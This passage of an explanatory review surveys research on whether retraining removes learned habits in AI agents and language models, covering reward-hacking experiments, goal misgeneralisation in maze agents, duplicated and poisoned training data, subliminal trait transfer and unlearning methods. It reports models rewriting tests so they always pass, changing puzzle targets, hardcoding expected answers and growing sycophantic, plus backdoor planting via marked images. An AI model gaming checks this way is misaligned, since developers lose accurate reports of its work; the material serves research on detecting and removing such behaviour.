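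Reward alone may not bring a habit back, because the new agent has to try the behaviour before training can reinforce it. This made a large difference in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models a number puzzle, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with each number used once. The model could edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test that would check it. Training rewarded the model for passing the test, with a smaller requirement about format. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to an easier one, or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The team checked the arithmetic separately and did not use the result in training.

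Of eight released models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. The team then repeated the experiment with those six, but first fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. The team had kept every solution that passed the test, including some in which o4-mini had cheated after failing to find an answer. These made up about 1.2% of the total, or fewer than 200 examples. After the same reinforcement learning as before, several of the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated the most, on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, still hardly cheated.

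Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. Each run started from the released model with its pretrained weights, so this wasn't retraining from scratch. But because the runs with and without the cheating examples shared that starting point, comparing them isolates the effect of removing those examples.

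The habit didn't return, even though the puzzle environment rewarded cheating exactly as much as before. The likely reason is that the model almost never tried it. If an agent shows a behaviour with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it never does so in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts has a 98% chance of never appearing in 20,000 attempts. One that occurs once in a thousand will appear about twenty times, and training can reinforce it each time. A few demonstrations can therefore matter a great deal if they raise a behaviour from the first rate to the second.

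Two of the eight models discovered cheating without any demonstrations, so removing demonstrations wouldn't have prevented this. A navigation agent that starts by moving at random will also eventually try an office door. Removal is more likely to work when the habit is hard to find by trial and error and no demonstration of it remains.

A habit that returns may take a different form. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on the demonstrations, nearly always cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without them, always changed the target. The models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may not fully explain the difference. A developer who checks a retrained model only for the original form of cheating could miss a new one.

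### When the remaining environments reward something similar

A model can also show a habit in tasks it never trained on. After the puzzle training, Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

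In the puzzles, the models had cheated by overriding the test or altering the problem, while on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward. This is plausible, but the HumanEval tasks used the same layout as the puzzles, which may have helped the habit carry over. The result also depends on another language model's judgments of which solutions counted as cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

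How far the habit spreads seems to depend on how similar the new tasks are to the training tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments where it could earn reward by cheating, then tested it on tasks outside the training set. Two of the evaluations used programming problems altered so that their tests contradicted the instructions. A model could pass those tests only by cheating or by writing code for that special case. On altered problems from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained programming exercises, the cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. It rose only slightly on altered problems from SWE-bench, which involve repairing existing software, and on single-answer tasks whose prompts revealed an exploitable grading method.

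gpt-oss-20b already cheated often on the single-answer tasks, so it had less room to get worse there, which complicates the comparison. Khursheed and colleagues also started every run from the released model or a further-trained version of it, never from fresh weights. Even so, the model cheated on problems it had never trained on, which is the counterpart of zero-shot performance for a habit. The researchers didn't test dropping some of the coding environments and training again.

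A habit learned on one task sometimes spreads to another that looks quite different. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an already fine-tuned model to cheat at coding. Its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

These experiments train a model in environment A and then test it in environment B. Their results predict that if a developer keeps A and drops B, the habit may well appear in B anyway. But if A taught the habit, the developer will want to drop A and keep B, which these experiments mostly don't test. Whether the habit then returns depends on what B rewards and whether the new model tries it. The closest test is in *Countdown-Code*, where the team removed the cheating demonstrations but left the environment in place.

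*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek-V3, exploited the scoring substantially more often on the same tasks. This suggests that the reinforcement learning stage contributed to the habit, but it doesn't show which environments within that stage were responsible.

The source of a habit can be hard to find in practice, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. The company's models developed a harmless habit of filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Much of the habit came from training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward for this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

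The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. They started from very different levels, and the habit remained much stronger in the setting that had rewarded it. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

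OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the model then in use mentioned creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it used the creature words more often than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 isn't a clean test of whether the habit survives without its source, because it had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with those words. The company has since removed the reward and filtered the data. Its account doesn't compare models trained from the same starting point with and without the Nerdy reward, so it doesn't show how much of the habit depended on that reward.

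### When training leaves the choice open

Sometimes the remaining environments neither reward nor discourage a habit. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, because the only rewarded object was a yellow line.

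In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested whether such agents simply prefer colour to shape. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. Each training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original. In a typical experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, here the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

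When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent in either case. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, while an agent moving at random needed 96.

Part of the explanation is that the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. An agent that has learned to use the green grid will notice a green line but may overlook a red one. Both methods work equally well during training, and the seed helps determine which one the agent learns. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents against a plain black background and offered them a red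 line and a green line, the preferences split roughly evenly, and many agents showed no strong preference.

The colour grids explain only part of the agents' behaviour. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Some agents were also unusual. Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

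All of these agents were new, and the researchers removed nothing from the training between runs. The study therefore shows how much behaviour can vary between retrainings even when the developer changes nothing deliberately. This variation makes a single retraining run hard to interpret. Suppose half of all training runs produce an agent that cuts through offices, whether or not building 7 is included. A developer who finds the habit in one agent and retrains once without building 7 has an even chance of seeing it disappear, and might then wrongly blame building 7.

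A better test is to train several agents with building 7 and several without it, and compare the shares that have the habit. If both true shares are one half and there are 20 agents in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16.

A gap of 30 percentage points could therefore easily arise by chance. With 100 agents in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.07.

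Retraining can also remove a habit by chance. If only one training run in 500 produces the original agent's habit, almost any retraining run would get rid of it, even one that used all the original data. But the new agent could have a different rare habit, and a developer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-500 outcome at least once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for the largest AI models.

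### What a fresh start removes

An agent that continues training may keep its old habits, just as the fine-tuned language models kept their old skills, while a new agent has no old habits. Brown and Young (2026) provide the best direct evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained some agents to reach a single goal, a coloured shape in a maze, and trained others on one such goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. The agents trained only on the second goal show what happens when a developer drops the first stage and starts again from scratch.

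After training, each agent entered mazes containing two objects, many of which it had never seen, and the team recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. They gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted the agent's choice. In one example, an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds, while an agent trained only on the red cross did not have that preference. Across the experiment, agents preferred a colour or shape from the first goal much more strongly than comparable agents whose training had never included it.

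Brown and Young also built a small mathematical model of how these preferences form. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In a simplified version, where the agent learns every colour and shape equally fast, training raises the goal's total value to a fixed level, say 1, and divides the increase equally between its two features. If every value starts at zero, the model gives these results.

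| Training | Red | Cross | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent in the second row values a blue diamond as much as a red cross, although blue diamonds earned it no reward in the last 3 million steps. Training on the red cross didn't lower the old values because it gave the agent no reason to avoid blue diamonds. In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.50 when the second stage begins, so training has to add only another 0.50, shared between red and cross. The earlier goal therefore also limits how much the agent learns to value crosses. Brown and Young found both effects in their agents.

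The full model gives some features more weight than others and predicts preferences fairly well. Its average prediction error was 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a version that used only the last goal and 0.37 for predicting equal probabilities for every outcome. A version that used both goals but left out their order did almost as well as the full model. So most of the influence came from having trained on a goal at all, regardless of order, and a restart without that goal removes this influence.

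But a restart can't remove preferences that the remaining goals also produce. No agent had ever trained with a circle, yet in the fitted model, training on diamonds raised the value of solid circles about a third as much as it raised the value of diamonds. A developer who dropped a circle-seeking task and kept a diamond-seeking one might therefore still get an agent that goes after circles. This evidence all comes from one type of network in one kind of maze. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, and seeds changed preferences considerably in the yellow-line mazes, so their conclusions are more reliable for averages over many agents than for individual examples.

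Early training can also do lasting damage to a network's features. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this first with image classifiers. They altered the training data for the first 1,000 passes, for example by starting with wrong labels and gradually correcting them, and then trained on the correct data for another 1,500 passes. After this further training, the networks were almost as accurate on the training pictures as a network that had used correct data throughout, but they were still considerably less accurate on new pictures.

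The team then trained fresh networks to copy the damaged networks' answers on the training pictures. The copies did as well on new pictures as networks trained on correct data from the start, even though they never received the true labels. So the damaged networks' answers on the training pictures were good enough to learn from, and the problem was in the features the networks used to produce them.

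Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse its old features if they are good enough, even when better ones are possible. They call the reused features *legacy features*. In another experiment, early features that supported only about 30% accuracy on the final task did little lasting harm, presumably because the network replaced them, but features that supported about 60% markedly reduced final accuracy. If the same holds for navigation, an agent that continues training without building 7 is most likely to keep the features it learned there that are fairly useful elsewhere.

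*Iterated Relearning*, a method proposed for reinforcement learning, repeatedly replaces the agent's network with a fresh one trained to imitate it. This improved scores on new levels in several video games, in one case without improving scores on the training levels. But although each new network learns new features, it keeps the old behaviour by design. If the old agent cuts through offices, its replacement will learn to do the same. Retraining from scratch avoids this because the new agent learns from rewards instead of copying its predecessor.

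An agent retrained from scratch can still form new legacy features. A reinforcement learning agent collects different experience as it improves, so its training data keep changing even if the environments stay the same. Igl and colleagues doubt that a new agent can simply train on data an earlier agent collected, because current algorithms need experience close to what the new agent would collect itself. But Ye and colleagues' agents learned well from stored experience, so this problem doesn't seem to apply to every task.

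With language models, the developer also has to decide how far back to restart. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking, used models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a standard stage of training, to ensure that any hacking came from the study's own training. A more recent released model may already have learned to hack during that earlier stage.

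## Can the behaviour return through data that were left in?

A behaviour can also survive retraining because the developer missed some of the data that taught it. Suppose building 7 has an identical copy, recorded as building 15. An agent retrained without one can learn the same things from the other, as with the two corridors that shared a shortcut. The agent's behaviour would look like the result that Ye and colleagues reported without any planted duplicates. Deleting building 15 solves the problem if the copy is responsible, but achieves almost nothing if the agent relies on general rules.

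### Retraining a second time

To tell the two apart, the developer can retrain twice, once without the removed environment u and once without u and every suspected copy of it. Call the first agent "retrained" and the second "strict". The skill that survived the first retraining then splits into two parts:

J(retrained, u) − J(random, u) = [J(retrained, u) − J(strict, u)] + [J(strict, u) − J(random, u)]

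The first bracket on the right is the part that depended on the copies, and the second is what the agent can learn from everything else. If removing the copies sharply lowers the reward in u, the agent was learning the behaviour from them. If the reward barely changes, either general rules explain the skill or the developer has missed more copies. The strict agent also trains in fewer environments, which could lower its reward for an unrelated reason. A fair comparison therefore needs a control that drops u and as many ordinary environments as there were copies, with several training runs of each kind.

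An arbitrary detail in u, such as the position of the storeroom in building 7, allows a quicker check. If the retrained agent reliably walks straight to the storeroom with nothing in view to guide it, some record of the building must have stayed in the data.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, used an arbitrary detail of this kind with image classifiers. In their scenario, an attacker copies part of a training set, adds the copies to it and later asks the developer to remove them. The originals stay, so the attacker can test the retrained model and accuse the developer of ignoring the request. In the experiment, the originals and the copies both carried a small mark that the network learned to associate with one chosen class. After retraining from scratch without the copies, the network still assigned 99.96% of the marked pictures to that class, compared with 99.98% before.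 The network could not have learned this association from unmarked pictures, so it must have learned it from the originals.

### Duplicated environments

The team ran a similar attack on grid-world agents. Here the attacker submits a copy of somebody else's environment. Because a developer could easily detect an exact copy, the team also trained a generator to change individual squares while keeping the agent's reward about the same. They prove that, for a fixed policy, the difference in reward between the two environments is at most

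γ/(1 − γ)² × (average change in next-state probabilities) × (largest average reward in any state).

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first term is 90, so the guarantee is loose unless the copy is very close to the original.

The table shows the average reward of agents trained with deep Q-learning and with DDPG, the two-network method from the earlier study. In the strict runs, the team assumed the developer could find every copy.

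| Agent | Removed environment | Its copy | A new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, original | 53.42 | 53.55 | 48.35 |
| Deep Q-learning, retrained with the copy | 52.05 | 51.53 | 44.13 |
| Deep Q-learning, strict | 50.65 | 51.22 | 43.88 |
| DDPG, original | 48.94 | 48.48 | 45.32 |
| DDPG, retrained with the copy | 45.42 | 45.15 | 42.62 |
| DDPG, strict | 42.92 | 41.32 | 44.12 |

When the team removed two environments instead of one, the deep Q-learning agent's reward in them went from 52.62 to 52.31.

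Ye and colleagues attribute the retrained agent's high reward to knowledge of the duplicated environment. But their strict run suggests that the copy contributed little to the deep Q-learning agent's success. Deleting it lowered the agent's reward in the removed environment by only another 1.40 points, to 50.65. The decremental method, which fine-tunes the agent to do badly there, brought the reward down to 41.38 when the copy was exact. For the strict run, Ye and colleagues do attribute the reward to the agent's ability to generalise.

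The earlier study supports the same conclusion, since its agents kept their performance without any planted copy. An accidental exact copy is very unlikely, because the agents trained in twenty grids, and a ten-by-ten grid with a fixed start and destination has more than ten trillion possible layouts even with ten obstacles.

The DDPG agent may have depended more on the copy. Without it, the agent's reward fell by another 2.50 points in the removed environment and 3.83 in the copy, and the agent did slightly worse in both than in a new environment. An agent that has lost whatever was specific to the layout should behave this way.

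These differences are too small to be conclusive. After the first retraining, the deep Q-learning agent's reward fell by 4.22 points in the new environment, where neither it nor the original agent had trained, but by only 1.37 in the removed one. Training on one fewer environment might explain part of that, but so might chance, and the team reports no spread across training runs. The results show that an agent can keep a high reward with a duplicate in its training set, but not that the duplicate was the reason.

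### Near-copies of pictures and text

The team's picture experiments separate the two causes better, because they compare removed pictures with new ones. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the original network labelled 84.1% of the removed pictures correctly. The team's filter found about half of the near-copies. A network retrained with the rest still in the data scored 75.9% on the removed pictures and 68.8% on new ones. With every near-copy gone, the scores were 69.5% and 67.7%. The leftover copies raised the network's score on the removed pictures by several points, but most of its accuracy came from learning what such pictures generally look like.

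Exact passages of text are harder to guess than the label of a picture, so leftover copies should matter more for language models. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) gave a model the first 25 tokens of every document in its training set and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted every 50-token passage the model could complete, wherever it occurred in the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

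Many of these passages had near-copies that differed by a few tokens, which an exact search can't find. Others followed a simple pattern such as counting, so the model could continue them without having memorised them. When the team used a stricter filter, which also deleted text that shared shorter runs of tokens with the passages, only about 1% survived. Near-copies may not explain the whole drop, because a filter broad enough to catch every copy can also remove some of the evidence for a general rule. For example, deleting everything that resembles a counting sequence also deletes text from which a model could learn to count.

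Liu and colleagues also found that no fixed length of overlap reliably defines a copy. They fine-tuned a model to complete a chosen text word for word, using data that contained no run of the specified length from that text. One method was to supply many shorter fragments. Building such data took deliberate effort and access to the whole text, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

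Fragments can also matter when nobody planted them. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied 177 email addresses that language models had begun to reproduce during fine-tuning, although the data held no exact duplicates of them. When the researchers deleted text containing the names in those addresses and repeated the round of training, the models no longer reproduced 167 of the addresses. These runs restarted from the previous checkpoint, so they show how overlapping text can trigger memorisation, but not what a fresh network would learn.

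### When the developer finds only some of the bad data

A developer may also know what kind of data caused a problem but be unable to find all of it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested retraining in this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They turned a few pixels white in the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 1% of the total, and labelled all 500 as class zero. A network trained on this data learns to put any picture with the white pixels in class zero. The team then removed the manipulated pictures that a developer had supposedly found, from 10% to 100% of them, and retrained from scratch on the rest of the data.

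They measured how often the retrained network correctly labelled new pictures containing the white pixels. They only plot these accuracies, but report that retraining brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80% of the manipulated pictures. The effect persisted even at 80%, so 100 leftover pictures out of roughly 50,000 could sustain it. Ordinary testing would have missed the effect, because retraining changed accuracy on unaffected pictures by only 0.75 percentage points, from 90.52%, averaged over all the fractions found.

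In a second experiment, the team swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. This time retraining helped steadily as the developer found more of the swapped pictures. A little arithmetic suggests why. If the developer finds a fraction α of the swapped pictures, the share of the remaining cat pictures with the label "dog" is

(1 − α)/(2 − α).

The share of wrong labels falls from 50% when α is zero to 33% when it is one half and 17% when it is 0.8, so the correct labels increasingly outnumber the wrong ones. In the white-pixel case, every manipulated picture left in the data is labelled "class zero", whether 500 remain or 100. Removing some of them makes the pattern rarer but adds no examples that contradict it.

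*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) extended this work by also varying the *regularity* of the corruption, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random labelling mistakes have low regularity, swapped cat and dog labels are in the middle, and a repeated mark has high regularity. When some of the corrupted data remained undiscovered, retraining failed more suddenly the more regular the corruption was. A few leftover examples are enough to teach the network a shared pattern, which it then applies to every similar picture, whereas a leftover random mistake usually affects only the mislabelled picture.

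If the same holds for agents, missing one building when removing the data could bring back the habit of cutting through offices in every building that has them, while a leftover record of a storeroom's position would affect only that storeroom. Neither team tested agents, though, and an agent that explores may learn that the corridor works just as well.

Goel and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to use the bad examples already found to search for the rest when the known examples are few, the data are complex and the manipulation is hard to detect. They also assumed that the developer's sample of bad examples was random. A real search will probably find the conspicuous examples first, and the ones it misses may all be of the same kind. Goel and colleagues conclude that a retrained model is not the gold standard when unknown manipulated data may remain, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk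 via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states the same.

### Traits passed on by unrelated data

Sometimes searching the leftover data would not help, because their content has no visible connection with the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues discovered such an effect and called it *subliminal learning*. In their experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, they instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes begins to name the cat as its favourite animal.

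This could matter for retraining if the new training data include text that the old model wrote. A developer might remove the environment that taught a habit but keep thousands of the old model's answers, none of which mention the habit.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. For any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

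Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To a first approximation, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input is only a list of numbers. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a network retrained from scratch to inherit anything this way, but a developer who returns to a shared pretrained checkpoint has less protection.

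Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They fine-tuned small language models to prefer an animal, then used these models as teachers and trained students on numbers they generated. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among only those students. All the models in the table have the 160-million-parameter Pythia design.

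| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

When the weights and data order differed, the effect was real but usually tiny, although the largest increase was 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The differences between the conditions were smaller in another family of models.

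Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher began a list with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these artificial lists still produced between 40% and 92% of the original transfer within the same model. A filter for words about animals would find nothing in either the original or the artificial lists.

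Other work from 2026 suggests limits to how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Tang and colleagues disagree, because they also observed transfer when they trained every weight of a small Pythia model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama 3 models hardly changed after training on a teacher's numbers. Yet its method could approximately recover the teacher's instruction from data that had not passed the trait to a student. Data can therefore carry information about a trait that one student doesn't pick up but another might.

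In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Students taken from step 2,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run acquired almost nothing from well-trained teachers, but students taken from step 4,000 could acquire a preference. A new network may therefore acquire almost nothing this way at first, but that period would last for less than 3% of its training. When students learned only from lists of numbers, transfer stayed weak until much later in pretraining.

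All these students had at least some ordinary pretraining and then trained almost entirely on the teacher's data. A network retrained from scratch would train on the old model's text mixed with everything else, which probably weakens the effect, but the experiments don't measure by how much. A developer could measure the effect by retraining with and without all the text the old model wrote. That requires records of where each piece of text came from, since the source may not be identifiable from the content.

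## What removes the behaviour when retraining does not, and how is removal checked?

Even after a developer has found every copy and leftover record, a retrained agent can learn the behaviour again if the remaining training rewards it, so the training also needs a signal against the behaviour. Suppose the agent loses one point per step, and cutting through a private office shortens its route by three steps. Dropping building 7 from the training leaves that three-point advantage in every other building with an office on the shortest route. If the developer instead keeps all twenty buildings and deducts four points whenever the agent enters an office, the corridor becomes the better route by one point, and ordinary training will favour it in every building.

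A deduction of two points would not work, because entering an office would still score one point more than staying out. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect when the agent enters an office. Researchers have tried several other signals, applying some to the old network and some to a new one.

### Making an agent fail in one environment

The decremental method of Ye and colleagues starts by letting the agent move at random in the removed environment and recording each step. The agent's own policy would explore badly here, because it would reach the destination quickly and record few states. The developer then fine-tunes the network to shrink this loss:

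average of ‖Q_new(s)‖∞ over removed states + average of ‖Q_new(s) − Q_old(s)‖∞ over other states

Q(s) is the list of estimates for the four moves in state s, and the double bars again mean the largest absolute value. The first term lowers the estimates in the removed environment, and the second penalises any change elsewhere. There are too many other states to include them all, so the team samples them evenly from the remaining environments.

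In grid 1, the agent's average number of steps rose from 19.34 to 55.8, and its average reward fell from −44 to −273.5. Its performance also changed in some of the other grids, including 18 and 19. Ye and colleagues call this over-unlearning and attribute it partly to similarities between grids, since lowering the estimates in one grid tends to lower them in others that produce similar inputs. The loss of reward grew when the team enlarged the grids from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, partly because a wandering agent takes longer paths in a larger grid. Lost reward is therefore a poor way to compare how much an agent has forgotten in environments of different sizes.

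The team's second method, *environment poisoning*, keeps the agent's training objective and changes the environment instead. A second learner, run by the developer, alters what happens after the agent's moves, for example by adding false obstacles. In each round, the second learner chooses an alteration, the agent trains in the altered environment, and the second learner receives a reward of

λ₁ × (change in the agent's policy) + λ₂ × (reward the agent earns in the other environments).

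The two λs set the balance between the terms. The second learner gradually finds alterations that change the agent's behaviour a lot without harming it elsewhere. Meanwhile, the agent learns moves that suit the altered layout but fail in the real one.

Poisoning one environment can change the agent's behaviour in others, although Ye and colleagues argue that it can't make the agent forget them, because the altered environment has the same states, actions and rewards. For example, if the agent learns in the altered grid 1 that going round an obstacle leads nowhere, it will also avoid going round the obstacle in grid 12 if it receives the same input there. The second term of the reward is meant to discourage such alterations, and in the experiments poisoning barely affected the other grids.

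The third method is the baseline that starts from fresh weights and trains in all the environments. For steps in the remaining environments, the loss is the usual squared gap between the estimates before and after a step. For steps in the removed environment, the sign is reversed:

−[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²

The formula only makes the agent's estimates inaccurate, although the team describes it as minimising the agent's reward. The loss is the negative of the squared error, so lowering it increases the error, which can grow in either direction. If the estimate for a good move starts slightly too high, training may push it higher, and the agent will keep choosing that move. The loss also has no lower limit, so the estimates can grow without bound unless the developer stops training or caps them. The method worked in the experiments, but the formula doesn't guarantee this result.

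The table gives the computing time for each method in the grid world.

| Method | Starting weights | Removing 1 of 20 grids (seconds) | Removing 10 of 100 grids (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decremental | Old | 18.80 | 64.83 |
| Poisoning | Old | 20.17 | 73.56 |
| Inverted loss | New | 196.97 | 742.51 |
| Ordinary retraining | New | 198.62 | 746.25 |

The two fine-tuning methods took about a tenth of the time and used about a tenth as many recorded steps. In the film recommender, both roughly halved the reward from the removed user's ratings, but they also caused the drop in accuracy described earlier. In the aircraft task, they tripled the number of collisions as a side effect.

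All three methods need the removed environment or stored steps from it. The decremental method explores the environment again, poisoning alters it, and the inverted loss uses labelled records of it. If the owner of building 7 also wants the floor plan and all the records deleted, the developer can't use any of these methods afterwards, but can still do ordinary retraining.

The signal may also have no effect in places that the developer didn't train on. After unlearning, the grid-world agents still did well in five unseen grids, as the team intended. But if the owner of building 7 moves a wall, the agent may treat the result as an unseen building and find its way around again. The team tested an environment that changed over time, but they had the agent unlearn all five versions, so the test doesn't cover a version the developer never had.

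### Confining the behaviour to a part that can be deleted

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, keep the unwanted data in the training but control which weights learn from it. A network learns by sending an error signal, the gradient, backwards through its layers. For labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, the developer blocks this signal everywhere except in a chosen region. If h is a layer's output and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the developer replaces h with

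m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but lets no error signal through. The output is unchanged, but only the parts where m is one learn from the example. After training, the developer deletes the region.

One of the team's experiments compares this with leaving data out. A small network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, and a decoder redrew the pictures from them. When the team trained the network on only the digits 0 to 4, or only 5 to 9, the 32 numbers still held enough information to redraw the other digits accurately. The network had learned features for pen strokes in general, much as the retrained agents had learned to go round obstacles in general.

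The team then trained a network on all ten digits, routing 0 to 4 to the first sixteen numbers and 5 to 9 to the other sixteen. They trained a separate decoder on the second group alone to see what it contained. This decoder redrew 5 to 9 well, but it produced almost the same picture for every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The result hardly varied across 20 runs. The training also included a penalty that kept the 32 numbers small, so routing may not be the only cause.

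Routing can also help when a developer has found only some of the unwanted data. In another experiment, the team trained small language models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to write about forests and trees. They added extra neurons to a new network, directed most of the learning from key words in the labelled tree stories to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the tree stories had labels, this worked better than any alternative the team tried, including retraining on filtered data.

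Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call *absorption*, in which unlabelled data of the same kind also train the chosen region. This probably happens because once the region predicts tree stories well, little error remains for other weights to correct. In a larger model, the team routed only the word "California" to a single component, but words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with it too. In ordinary retraining, the new network learns the unwanted behaviour from the examples a filter misses, but with routing, many of those examples may instead train the part that the developer will delete.

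The team also tested routing on a reinforcement learning agent that could go to two kinds of squares, called diamonds and ghosts. With labels on 1% of the training data, they separated the two behaviours well enough that deleting the ghost module steered the agent towards diamonds. This is promising for removing habits, because an agent can look for diamonds without also looking for ghosts. Routing would probably have done less for grid 1 in the earlier experiments, because even with the steps from grid 1 routed to a separate region, the rest of the network would learn to go round obstacles from the other nineteen grids.

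### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to copy a model that had never learned Korean, but the bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly afterwards. A network trained from scratch to copy the same model learned it slowly. A developer who already had such a model would not need to unlearn anything, so the team looked for a more practical model to copy.

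Researchers first applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model. One such method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens in Korean text, while keeping its normal predictions in English. On its own, this only suppresses Korean, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. The researchers then trained a fresh network to copy the suppressed model's outputs, a process called *distillation*. The copy relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on English. This is because the fresh network learns from the teacher's uninformative Korean outputs and has no older Korean skill for fine-tuning to restore.

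How well the copy resists relearning depends on how well the first step worked. In the arithmetic experiments, MaxEnt left a teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method, RMU, left the teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the copy resisted relearning less well.

Training a complete copy is expensive, so the team also tried restarting the network only partly. Their method, UNDO, damages the suppressed model's weights before the copying begins:

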